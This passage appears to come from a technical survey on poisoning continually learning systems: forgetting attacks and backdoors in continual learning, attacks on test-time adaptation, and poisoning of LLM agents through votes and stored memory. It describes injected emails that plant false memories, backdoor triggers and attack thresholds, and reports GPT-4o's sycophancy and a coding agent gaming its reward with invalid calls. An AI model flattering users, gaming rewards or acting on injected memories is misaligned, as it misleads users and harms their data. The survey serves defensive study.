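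Penalty methods are also vulnerable to attacks that erase old abilities. They usually discard old data to save memory or protect privacy, so the operator can measure accuracy only on the newest task. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) exploit this in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*. They train a network to add noise to every image in the fifth task, so that a model learning that task gets worse at one chosen earlier task but not at the others.

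On permuted MNIST, where each task shuffles the pixels of handwritten digits in its own fixed way, the attack cut accuracy on the first task from 90.3% to 60.1% with EWC. With synaptic intelligence (SI), a similar penalty method, it cut accuracy from 91.0% to 51.9%. Accuracy on the new task fell by only about one point, so an operator watching that task would have noticed little. Random noise lowered first-task accuracy by at most four points. The attack had less effect on split MNIST, where each task has two digits. With EWC, forgetting had already reduced first-task accuracy to 43.2% without an attack, and the attack lowered it only to 38.3%.

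Han and colleagues give the attacker the data from every task. Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023), in *BrainWash*, remove that requirement. Their attacker has the current model and the newest task's data, and does not know which penalty method the victim uses. He first reconstructs substitutes for the old data by adjusting artificial images until the model assigns them to old classes. Then he adds a small amount of noise to each new training image, chosen to maximise

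loss on the reconstructed old data − η × loss on the clean new data

after a simulated training step. A "reckless" attacker sets η to zero and doesn't care whether the new task fails. A "cautious" one gives up some damage to keep accuracy on the new task acceptable, in case the operator checks it. Abbasi and colleagues report severe forgetting across a range of penalty methods.

An attacker can do substantial damage with even less. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has the data for only one task and no access to the model. The victim model learns CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes each, using LwF, a method that penalises changes in the model's outputs instead of its weights. The attacker blurs every training image in one of the third task's two classes,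 so the network can tell the classes apart by sharpness without learning what they look like.

By the end of training, accuracy on the first two tasks was 43.8%, compared with 62.3% in the clean run. On the last two it was 50.2%, compared with 63.9%. When Pawlak and colleagues trained a network on all ten classes together, the same blurred images did not harm the other tasks' classes. This contrast is direct evidence that learning in sequence can make the same poison more damaging, at least for a learner that keeps no old examples.

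A stronger penalty shifted the damage from later to earlier tasks. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced the loss on later tasks from 12.6 points to 7.4 but increased the loss on earlier tasks from 3.1 points to 7.1. A system that remembers more of its earlier tasks can lose more on them. LwF also computes its penalty on the new images, so blurred images may distort the protection it provides.

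The CIFAR-10 experiment also shows how a system can seem to recover when it has not. Just after the poisoned task, accuracy on that task was 45.8%, compared with 67.2% in the clean run. By the end, accuracy had fallen to 41.9% in the poisoned run and 50.2% in the clean one. The gap shrank from 21 points to 8 because the clean system forgot the task faster. A recovery time based on the gap alone would count this as partial recovery.

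### Replay

The effect of replay on poison depends on which old examples the system replays. When Pawlak and colleagues gave a learner a store of 2,000 past images, blurring one class no longer harmed the other tasks. Accuracy on the earlier tasks was 73.8%, compared with 73.9% without the attack. They point out that their set-up unrealistically guarantees that the images stored before the attack are clean.

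Li and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the poison arrives in the first task and the system later replays material from that task. The table gives results on CoraFull after 34 clean tasks. In one version of the test, the system is given the task each input belongs to and chooses between two classes, while in the other it chooses among all 70. After the first task, every backdoor succeeded about 100% of the time.

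| Attack during the first task | Success, task known | Clean accuracy, task known | Success, task unknown | Clean accuracy, task unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.8% | – | 78.1% |
| Eight ordinary graph backdoors | 50–55% | 72–86% | 3% | 14–19% |
| Latent attack, adapted to graphs | 83.2% | 81.6% | 3.0% | 39.3% |
| BadGCL | 99.5% | 92.5% | 98.7% | 77.9% |

The ordinary backdoors may have disappeared in both versions, since a system that guesses between two classes picks the attacker's about half the time. But this is weak evidence that clean data removes backdoors, because with the task unknown, these systems had forgotten nearly everything and lost most of their clean accuracy too. BadGCL's trigger survived in a system that still worked normally, which is much stronger evidence that a backdoor can last.

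In another experiment, Li and colleagues repeated the first task later in the sequence, and the backdoor's success rate rose again. They describe the repetition as benign and compare it to replay. But if the repeated data still contained the original poison, the system was learning the poison a second time.

Generative replay avoids storing real data by having a second network produce imitations of old examples. Liu and Ditzler attacked it during the last two of five tasks to make the system forget the first. On split MNIST, accuracy on the first task was 87.1% without an attack. It fell to 22.9% when mislabelled examples of the first task made up 1% of the training data in the last two tasks, and to 4.3% when they made up 5%.

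Their results on rotated MNIST, where each task turns the digits by a different angle, compare generative replay with EWC, a penalty method. Without an attack, generative replay scored 93.3% on the first task and EWC scored 63.2%. With 1% mislabelled examples, generative replay fell to 49.6%, but EWC fell only to 60.8%. EWC probably lost less because its penalty slows all new learning, including that of false labels. The penalty gave little protection at 5%, where EWC fell to 33.0% and generative replay to 16.5%.

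PACOL, a subtler attack that keeps the correct labels, did less damage. At 5%, it reduced generative replay's accuracy on the first split MNIST task from 87.1% to 65.7%. On split CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 75.6%, so the threat to systems that handle more complex images may be smaller than the MNIST results suggest.

An attacker can also interfere with replay without adding or changing any data. In Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026), in *Amnesia*, the attacker is an insider who controls only which stored examples the system replays. The total number of replays stays fixed, so extra practice on some classes means less practice on others. The insider gives each class *c* a score *u*, an estimate of how much harm extra replay of that class would do, and chooses the class shares *p* to maximise

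Σ *u*(*c*) × *p*(*c*)

while keeping *p* within a set distance δ of the normal shares, so that an automatic audit of the replay log finds nothing unusual.

Suppose the store holds ten classes in equal numbers and the system replays 100 examples at a time. If the audit allows 5% of the replays to move between classes, the insider can replay one class 15 times and another 5 times, instead of 10 times each. The second class gets half its usual replays in every batch. A variant that measures distance with KL divergence instead makes smaller changes across all the classes.

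Sharshar and colleagues tested both variants on four replay methods, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and CORe50, a collection of object images. The attack consistently lowered final accuracy and increased forgetting. The variant that moves replays between a few classes did more damage than the KL variant, but it was easier to detect, especially with audits that limited the change to each class. The KL variant mostly escaped detection. The attack has no effect if extra replay of every class would do equal harm, or if the audit allows no deviation.

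### Added components

Some systems prevent forgetting by giving each task its own part of the model. TPP, one of the systems that Li and colleagues attacked, keeps a shared network frozen and learns a separate prompt, a small set of extra inputs, for each task. Later tasks never change the first task's prompt, and BadGCL's success rate against TPP was still 100% after the last task on every dataset.

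This separation could make repair easier than in a system with shared weights, which has no separate part to delete. If the backdoor is only in the first task's prompt, the operator can delete that prompt and train a new one on clean data without affecting the other tasks.

A backdoor persists less well when tasks are only partly separated. Guo and colleagues tested XdG, a method that switches on a different set of neurons for each task, though the sets can overlap. They used a language model that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. During the first of ten tasks, they added the name of a baseball player, Ray Lankford, to 10% of the hockey posts and labelled those posts as baseball. The backdoor's success rate averaged 93.4% over the ten tasks and was 85% after the last. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point per task on average.

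### What the attacker has to know

The attacks that cause forgetting require very different kinds of access. The table gives end-of-training accuracy on the earlier tasks they damaged.

| Attack | What the attacker has | What he poisons | Victim | Accuracy without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Data from all tasks, the current model | Every image in the last of five tasks | EWC, permuted MNIST | 90.3%, 60.1% |
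| Liu and Ditzler, false labels | Examples of the target task | 1% of the data in the last two of five tasks | Generative replay, split MNIST | 87.1%, 22.9% |
| Liu and Ditzler, PACOL without the model | Similar data to the target task, the new tasks' data | 5% of the data in the last two of five tasks | Generative replay, split MNIST | 87.1%, 63.7% |
| Pawlak and colleagues | Data from one task | Every image in one of ten classes | LwF, CIFAR-10 | 62.3%, 43.8% |

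Keeping the model secret does not help much against PACOL. In the split MNIST experiment, an attacker who knew the model's weights reduced accuracy to 65.7%, while one who did not even know its architecture reduced it to 63.7%. The second attacker trained a substitute model on data of the same kind, which is realistic if the old task used public or easily collected data. BrainWash requires the victim's current weights. An outsider might have them if the operator publishes each version, but usually not if the model runs on a private server and changes every hour.

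An attacker who only sends data to a mixed stream would struggle to carry out Pawlak and colleagues' attack. Blurring only 80% of the images in the chosen classes, instead of all of them, made the attack much weaker. A data supplier could carry it out if the operator trains on one supplier's batch at a time. The attack was harmless in joint training, which suggests that mixing suppliers' data before training would remove much of that advantage.

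The most persistent backdoors require even more control. In both BadGCL and the latent attack, the attacker runs the training for a whole task. Someone who publishes a pretrained model for others to update can do that, but someone who sends spam to a filter can't. These results are therefore a good reason to distrust a starting model from an unknown source, but much weaker evidence that a user could plant an equally durable backdoor just by submitting examples.

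### From task sequences to real streams

Few of these experiments resemble the spam filter's loop. Guo and colleagues train on each task's data 100 times before moving on to the next, and Pawlak and colleagues 200 times. Both then test on held-out data, so they can measure how long damage lasts across tasks, but not how many wrong answers users would have received during the attack. Repeated training also gives the system many chances to learn each poisoned example, whereas a spam filter may learn from each message only once.

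In most of these experiments, old tasks also never return. A model that forgets the first task gets no more genuine examples to relearn it from, so the damage looks permanent. But a spam filter keeps receiving ordinary mail, which should restore much of what an attack made it forget. The risk of lasting damage is greater for rare inputs. If an attack in May makes the filter forget what genuine tax notices look like, it may have no chance to relearn until the next tax season, when mistakes would matter most.

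Backdoors differ because ordinary mail does not contain the trigger, so the filter gets examples that contradict the backdoor only when someone uses it. If a spammer sends a thousand advertisements containing the trigger and some recipients report them, the filter starts to learn that the trigger indicates spam. The experiments above do not include this correction, because they test the trigger on held-out inputs and never train on the corrected answers. A backdoor that is used often may therefore fade faster in a live system than in these tests, but an attacker who saves it for a single important message would avoid that correction.

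## Models that adapt to the very inputs they are tested on

A model that learned road signs from clear photographs makes more mistakes in fog. Test-time adaptation tries to reduce these mistakes by updating the model on the foggy images it has to classify, without labels. The spam filter receives a label after each prediction, so honest users can eventually correct anything false it learns, but a model adapting at test time never gets that correction. Many of these methods also adapt to a batch of inputs before classifying it, which reverses the order of test-then-train scoring.

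### Normalisation and confidence

Most of the methods that researchers have attacked use one or both of two mechanisms. The first recomputes normalisation statistics. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal signal, or activation:

normalised value = (activation − mean) / standard deviation

An ordinary network normalises its activations using the mean and standard deviation from its training images. Fog in the test images shifts many activations in the same direction, so the old mean no longer centres them. An adapting network uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch instead, which removes any shift shared by the whole batch. The result for each image then depends on the other images in the batch.

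The second mechanism updates weights to make predictions more confident. TENT, a widely used method, adjusts a scale and a shift after each normalisation so as to reduce the entropy of the predictions:

entropy = −Σ *p*(class) × log *p*(class)

Entropy is highest when the model divides its probability evenly among the classes, and zero when it puts all of it on one class. If the model gives an image a 60% chance of being a stop sign, reducing the entropy of that prediction raises that percentage, whether or not the image shows a stop sign. Reducing entropy helps only if the model's top predictions are mostly right.

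TENT discards each batch's statistics after processing it but keeps the updated weights. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) explains that TENT classifies each batch using that batch's own statistics and the weights left by the previous batch.

### How one image changes the answer for another

Suppose a model has a single activation and answers "stop sign" when the normalised value is above zero. Five users each send one image. In the first version of the batch, the fifth user's image has an activation of 5. In the second, that user sends an altered image with an activation of 15.

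| Image | Activation | Normalised value, harmless batch | Normalised value, attacked batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 2 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| Second user | 4 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Victim | 6 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Fourth user | 8 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Attacker | 5, then 15 | 0 | +1.8 |

The altered image raises the mean from 5 to 7 and the standard deviation from 2 to about 4.5. The model stops recognising the victim's stop sign, although the victim's image has not changed. The other three users get the same answers in both versions. A frozen model with a training mean of 5 would have classified the victim's image correctly each time.

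The attacked batch can also affect later ones through the weights. Let each score be the normalised value plus a shift *b*, which starts at zero, and let the probability of a stop sign be *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). One step of entropy reduction changes *b* by

learning rate × average of [score × *p* × (1 − *p*)]

In the harmless batch, the positive and negative scores cancel, so *b* stays at zero. In the attacked batch, the average is about −0.028, so with a learning rate of 1, chosen to make the effect easy to see, *b* becomes −0.028. If the harmless batch then arrives repeatedly, *b* keeps falling, because the scores now lean slightly negative and each step pushes them further in that direction. After about two dozen harmless batches, *b* falls below −0.5 and the model misclassifies the victim's image with no attacker present.

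### What the attacker can see and where his inputs go

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, assumed an insider who knows the model's weights and can read every other input in the batch. He wants the model to misclassify one image as a class he chooses. He can't alter that image, so he repeatedly adjusts the pixels of a few images of his own and recalculates the batch statistics after each adjustment.

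Each batch held 200 images. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial noise, blur and weather, ten malicious images produced the attacker's chosen error in 92.8% to 99.5% of trials, depending on the adaptation method. On CIFAR-10-C, which applies similar corruptions to CIFAR-10, ten images succeeded in about a quarter of trials, and forty succeeded in 83% to 93%. In a separate test of general damage on ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on everyone else's images from 47.8% to 79.0% for a model that adapts only its batch statistics. Wu and colleagues left the weight updates out of most of their attack calculations, so their results are mainly evidence about shared batch statistics. This attack could not affect other users if the service processed each user's images in a separate batch and kept nothing afterwards.

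The attacker in Cong and colleagues' paper can't see the model's weights, its outputs or anyone else's images. Against most methods, he trains a substitute model on similar data and sends images designed to mislead it. The researchers tracked the damage on 1,000 separate images. In their best-known result, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 41.8% after ten poisoned images, which were ordinary pictures with random noise added.

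That result comes from DUA, a method that keeps running averages of the normalisation statistics and gives early images more weight. By its update formula, the first ten images supply about 55% of the average, while ten that arrive after several hundred others supply about 5%. Attacking TENT took far more poisoned images. Forty batches, or 8,000 images, lowered its accuracy on foggy images by 12.5 points.

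The damage to DUA was also reversible. After 500 clean images, accuracy on blurred images returned to about 66%, whether 50 or 500 poisoned images had come first. By then the poisoned images made up less than a tenth of the running averages. When the 500 clean images came before 500 poisoned ones, accuracy ended at 44.4%. The other methods broadly followed the same pattern, so the runaway shift in the five-image example is not inevitable in a real network.

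*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that these experiments gave attackers unrealistic advantages. Wu and colleagues assumed an insider who could read private data and up-to-date weights, while Cong and colleagues let their attacker deliver all the poison before anyone else used the system. The second criticism is only partly fair, because Cong and colleagues also mixed poison into clean streams. In those tests, poisoning a fifth of TENT's inputs lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 11.6 points.

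Su and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's starting weights, which are often public, but sees only the answers to his own inputs. He uses those answers to keep an approximate copy of the changing model. His poison arrives in separate batches between those of honest users, so it has to do its damage mainly by changing the model's weights. With poison making up half the stream on CIFAR-10-C, adapted versions of Wu and colleagues' attack and Cong and colleagues' attack raised TENT's error rate from 19.7% to only 26.0% and 33.8%, respectively. Su and colleagues' strongest attack raised it to 73.9%. On the same data set, CoTTA, which averages its weights over time and randomly restores some original ones, was much harder to damage. No attack raised its error rate by more than two points when the poison was spread evenly through the stream, or by more than five when it was concentrated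 in a short period.

Half of all inputs is a large share for one attacker to control. When the share was 10%, the strongest attack still raised TENT's error rate from 20.7% to 39.2%. The error rate of EATA, which ignores inputs the model is very uncertain about, rose from 18.0% to 22.2%. Su and colleagues describe their attacks as effective at every share they tested, but that overstates the four-point rise for EATA.

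More recent work suggests that sharing a batch with the victim can matter more than knowing the victim's data. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) studies an attacker who knows the starting model but not the adaptation method or anyone else's inputs, and whose images share a batch with the victims'. The attacker designs these images so that the model gives a chosen answer to any image with a trigger, such as a small patch, and treats other images much as before. Across three data sets and five adaptation methods, the model gave the chosen answer for 67% to 97% of images with the trigger, compared with less than 4% without the attack.

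The result resembles a backdoor, but the attacker never touches the original training, and he needs his own images in the victim's batch. The attack still succeeded about 80% of the time when the batch mean was replaced with a median, which one extreme image can't move far. CoTTA reduced the success rate to about 13%, but the attacker raised it to 41% by blurring, cropping and flipping his images.

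*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) studies devices that adapt separately and periodically merge their models. Attackers did the most damage with full knowledge but still did some with limited knowledge. More frequent merging strengthened both attacks.

Language models can also adapt without labels. In one form of test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this training on a stream of reasoning problems mixed with jailbreak prompts, which try to make a model break its safety rules. Models that already resisted the jailbreak prompts became safer, vulnerable models became more harmful, and both got worse at reasoning. As with TENT, the training strengthened whatever the model already tended to do.

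### Collapse with no attacker

Inputs that nobody has tampered with can also cause errors if they are too similar. Suppose a car passes several stop signs, and the one-activation model receives a batch with values of 6, 7, 9 and 10. With the training mean of 5, it would classify all four correctly. But the batch mean is 8, so the first two values become negative and the model misclassifies them. Normalising by the batch has removed the feature that the images share. Runs of similar images are common in real streams, such as the holiday photographs that Hammoud and colleagues studied.

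Small errors can also build up over a long stream. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced streams of 7.5 million images in which one kind of corruption gradually gives way to another while the difficulty stays constant. The paper defines a model as collapsed if its accuracy falls below that of the frozen original. The table compares average accuracy on the medium-difficulty streams with results on an earlier benchmark a tenth as long.

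| Method | Earlier benchmark | Long streams |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Batch statistics only | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| TENT | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% |

ETA reduces entropy but skips inputs that are very uncertain or too similar to earlier ones. It did very well on the shorter benchmark but collapsed almost completely on the longer streams. EATA adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values, which prevented collapse here. When the network was a vision transformer instead, EATA's accuracy fell to 38.5%, below the frozen model's 42.0%. The model that adapted only its batch statistics did not collapse, presumably because it carries nothing from one batch to the next.

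RDumb runs ETA but restores the original weights after every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images. It matched or beat all the more elaborate methods in the comparison. Resetting loses little accuracy because ETA needs only about 12,500 images to reach its best accuracy on a new corruption.

Later methods have improved on fixed resets. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports lower error rates than periodic resetting on four data sets, whatever the reset frequency. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) presents a method that resets part of the model when collapse appears close. The method's average accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 35.9% for the best fixed interval and 7.7% for the shortest, so a badly chosen interval can greatly reduce accuracy. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026)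 reports that accuracy drops sharply just after each reset. Periodic resetting is still a useful baseline, because a more complicated method that can't beat it is hard to justify.

A full reset also removes any poison stored in the weights, so the poison can last only until the next reset. Resetting does not stop attacks through shared batch statistics, which the attacker can repeat in the next batch.

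### Comparing an attack with two baselines

Measuring the harm from any poisoning attack requires a clean run for comparison, which here means running the adapting model without the attack. Adaptation can also fail on its own, so the experiment needs a frozen model too, to show whether adapting was still worthwhile. Su and colleagues report both. The table gives error rates when poison makes up half the stream and is spread evenly through it.

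| Data set and method | Frozen | Adapting, no attack | Adapting, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, TENT | 43.8% | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA | 43.8% | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C, TENT | 46.2% | 60.3% | 92.1% |
| ImageNet-C, TENT | 82.1% | 63.5% | 78.0% |

On CIFAR-100-C, the attacked model's error was 46 points higher than the frozen model's, but 14 of those points appeared without any attack. Someone who compared only these two models would wrongly blame the attacker for all 46. On ImageNet-C, the attack added 14.5 points of error, but the attacked model still made fewer errors than the frozen one, so an operator choosing between the two would do better to keep the model adapting.

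One supposed attack on CIFAR-100-C reduced TENT's error rate from 60.3% to 33.9%, possibly because the altered images interrupted a collapse that was already under way. Readers can tell that the unattacked model was failing only by comparing it with the frozen model, which had an error rate of 46.2%.

The share of poisoned inputs also matters. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) plots accuracy as the attacked share of each batch rises from zero to 100% in five-point steps, alongside the accuracy of a version that does not adapt. A plot like this can show how much poison it takes before adapting does worse than leaving the model alone. The unattacked run also has to be as long as the attacked one. Otherwise, a collapse like ETA's, which the shorter benchmark missed, could be wrongly blamed on the attack.

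## Language-model agents that learn from users and stored memories

Unlike a model that adapts at test time, a product built on a language model usually gets some feedback on whether its answers were right. Users accept or reject suggestions, click thumbs up or down, or complain, and companies can train on these reactions. Many assistants also save notes during one conversation and read them in later ones.

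### Which products change during use

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its models unusually often. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company updates Composer, its coding agent. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from user interactions, turns them into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no significant decline. The whole cycle takes about five hours, longer than Tab's, and resembles the spam filter's Sunday retraining on a much shorter schedule.

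ChatGPT's memory changes much faster than its model weights. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources the memory feature can use. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a background process called "dreaming" that picks out useful information from old chats.

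Claude saves notes by topic during a conversation, so it can already use them in the next one (Anthropic, *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*). An older version of this memory feature, still available on Enterprise plans, rewrites a summary every 24 hours. For developers who build their own agents, Anthropic offers a tool that keeps memories as files, which the developer's application stores and controls.

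| System | What changes | How often | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Model weights | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | Users of Tab |
| Cursor Composer | Model weights | As often as every five hours | Users of the new version |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Model weights | Five major updates in about a year | ChatGPT's users |
| ChatGPT memory | Saved notes and a summary | Continually | One account |
| Claude memory | Notes filed by topic | During conversations | One account |

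Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is weak evidence about poisoning by users, though people often cite it as an early case. Microsoft promised that Tay would get smarter as people chatted with it, then withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist abuse. The company blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability that it did not describe. The episode shows how quickly hostile users can find a public chatbot, but reporters found that some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Microsoft has not published a technical account of what Tay stored, whether its weights changed, or whether one user's messages altered its replies to others.

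### How approval becomes a training signal

Cursor uses reinforcement learning, which gives each output a numerical reward and makes high-reward outputs more likely. In the simplified version that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe, a Tab suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it. Showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

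0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Training therefore favours suggestions that users accept more than a quarter of the time. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

The same formula shows how much false approval an attacker would need. Suppose honest programmers accept an insecure line of code 10% of the time, so its expected reward is −0.15 and training suppresses it. If a share *q* of these suggestions go to accounts that an attacker controls, and he always accepts them, then

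*p* = *q* + 0.1(1 − *q*)

This exceeds 0.25 once *q* is more than one sixth. The attacker must therefore account for more than a sixth of the occasions on which that suggestion appears, which would be very difficult for common code but perhaps possible for a library that few people use. Cursor's posts describe no such attack, and the calculation ignores any filtering of suspicious accounts.

Composer's training went wrong without an attacker. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Failed tasks earned a negative reward while invalid calls earned none, so training encouraged invalid calls on tasks the agent was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the agent's edits, so the agent could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying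 question instead of attempting a risky change. Engineers noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward.

In both cases, the average reward alone could have looked good. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain in live training than in a simulation, because real users object when they don't get what they need. Their argument is reasonable for faults that users notice. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often than the earlier version's, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Neither measure would reveal insecure code that users accepted without noticing the problem.

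### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the model had clearly become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

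In the longer post, published on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. To see how that could happen, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

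| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The flattering answer wins once user approval makes up more than 40% of the total.

User approval was also part of the test that should have caught the problem. Before launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared measures such as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These users seemed to like it. It also generally did well on standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

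If users reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model flatter them more, and the model then scores higher on a test based on their ratings. The visible score had the same problem, but here the feedback came from honest users saying what they liked. The episode doesn't show that the ratings alone caused the change, because the update also altered how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

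### Votes that insert false knowledge

Honest ratings can distort how a model behaves toward users. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dishonest ratings can also change what it treats as fact. The attacker is an ordinary user who can write prompts and vote on the answers but can't write the answers. He prompts the model so that it sometimes gives a false answer, and upvotes that answer when it appears. The company later trains the model on his votes along with everyone else's, so the effect reaches all users.

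The main experiment trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. One false claim was that an invented animal called a "wag" exists. The model chose the false statement in 5% of two-option questions before training and 51% after, or 65% if the attacker's requests had included the targeted question. Guessing would give 50%, so the 51% result suggests that the attack mostly removed the model's preference for the true answer. The 65% result is better evidence that the model had learned the false one. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so that test would not have revealed the attack.

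The attack was much weaker when the question offered no options. With up to 5,000 training examples, the model kept its original answer to open questions about the invented animal even when 40% of the examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers. The model learned insecure programming more easily. After training on data that was 10% poisoned, 60% of its solutions to open-ended coding tasks switched off a security check on web connections. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a pattern the model already knows is easier than making it contradict its existing knowledge.

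In multiple-choice tests with false financial news, the number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. The model chose the false headline 34% of the time without poisoning and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. Ordinary votes about recipes or holiday plans do little to correct a false claim about the stock market. Genuine data protected Kloft and Laskov's anomaly detector much better, because every genuine point affected the same average.

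These experiments used simulated votes and did not test a commercial service, which might filter votes. The effect seems to depend on the training method. The main results used KTO, which learns from separate approvals and disapprovals. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the reported effect on multiple-choice answers was only 11%, and the false claim appeared in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call the results of the two methods comparable, but these figures do not support that.

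### From an email into memory and out again

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email, and the email falsely states that the user wants every outgoing invoice copied to an outside address. An assistant without memory might leak one invoice. One that saves the statement as the user's preference might leak every invoice from then on. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides such an attack into three stages. The meaning of the false statement has to enter long-term memory, a later request has to retrieve it, and the agent has to act on it. The overall success rate is

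P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(used, if retrieved)

Early research assumed that the attacker could write to the memory directly. *AgentPoison* (2024) planted records in the memories of three agents, designed so that a request containing a trigger would retrieve them, without any training of the model. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presented MINJA, an attack that requires only an ordinary user account. The attacker's conversations leave misleading records of how to handle a certain kind of request, which the agent later treats as examples. In a medical system, a question about one patient's prescription could lead the agent to another patient's data. On average, across agents for medical records, shopping and general questions, 98.2% of attempts to store such records succeeded and 76.8% of attacks produced the intended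 reasoning.

MINJA assumes that all users share one memory. Dong and colleagues support this by citing a ChatGPT setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which they say lets users share saved memories. But according to OpenAI's help page, the setting allows the company to use chats and remembered information to improve its models. That doesn't let one user's assistant search another user's memories.

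In 2026, research moved towards attackers who never talk to the agent. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes earlier work in which attackers used web pages to get agents to store harmful instructions, and studies poison that arrives through the agent's tools. *MemPoison* (2026) studies memory systems that save only selected facts, so an attack works only if the system saves the poison. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested six classes of attack on two agents and found an average success rate of 50.46%. Attacks succeeded more often when an agent read and wrote memory more readily.

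Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the three stages separately in *Hidden in Memory*. Their attacker controls only a document or web page that the user gives to the assistant. The table shows results for false memories designed to change an agent's actions, tested with later requests on a related subject.

| Model | Stored | Retrieved, if stored | Used, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
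| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

Nearly all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's advantage came from not storing the false memory. When the memory was stored, the model still acted on it in 60% of related tasks. Across all three stages, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model. Storage also depended on the surrounding software. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools the way other companies' assistants do.

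The complete attack succeeded at most 5% of the time on unrelated requests. Like a backdoor whose trigger is absent, a false memory about invoices can therefore go unnoticed while the user asks about travel or recipes, and a tester has to ask about invoices to find it.

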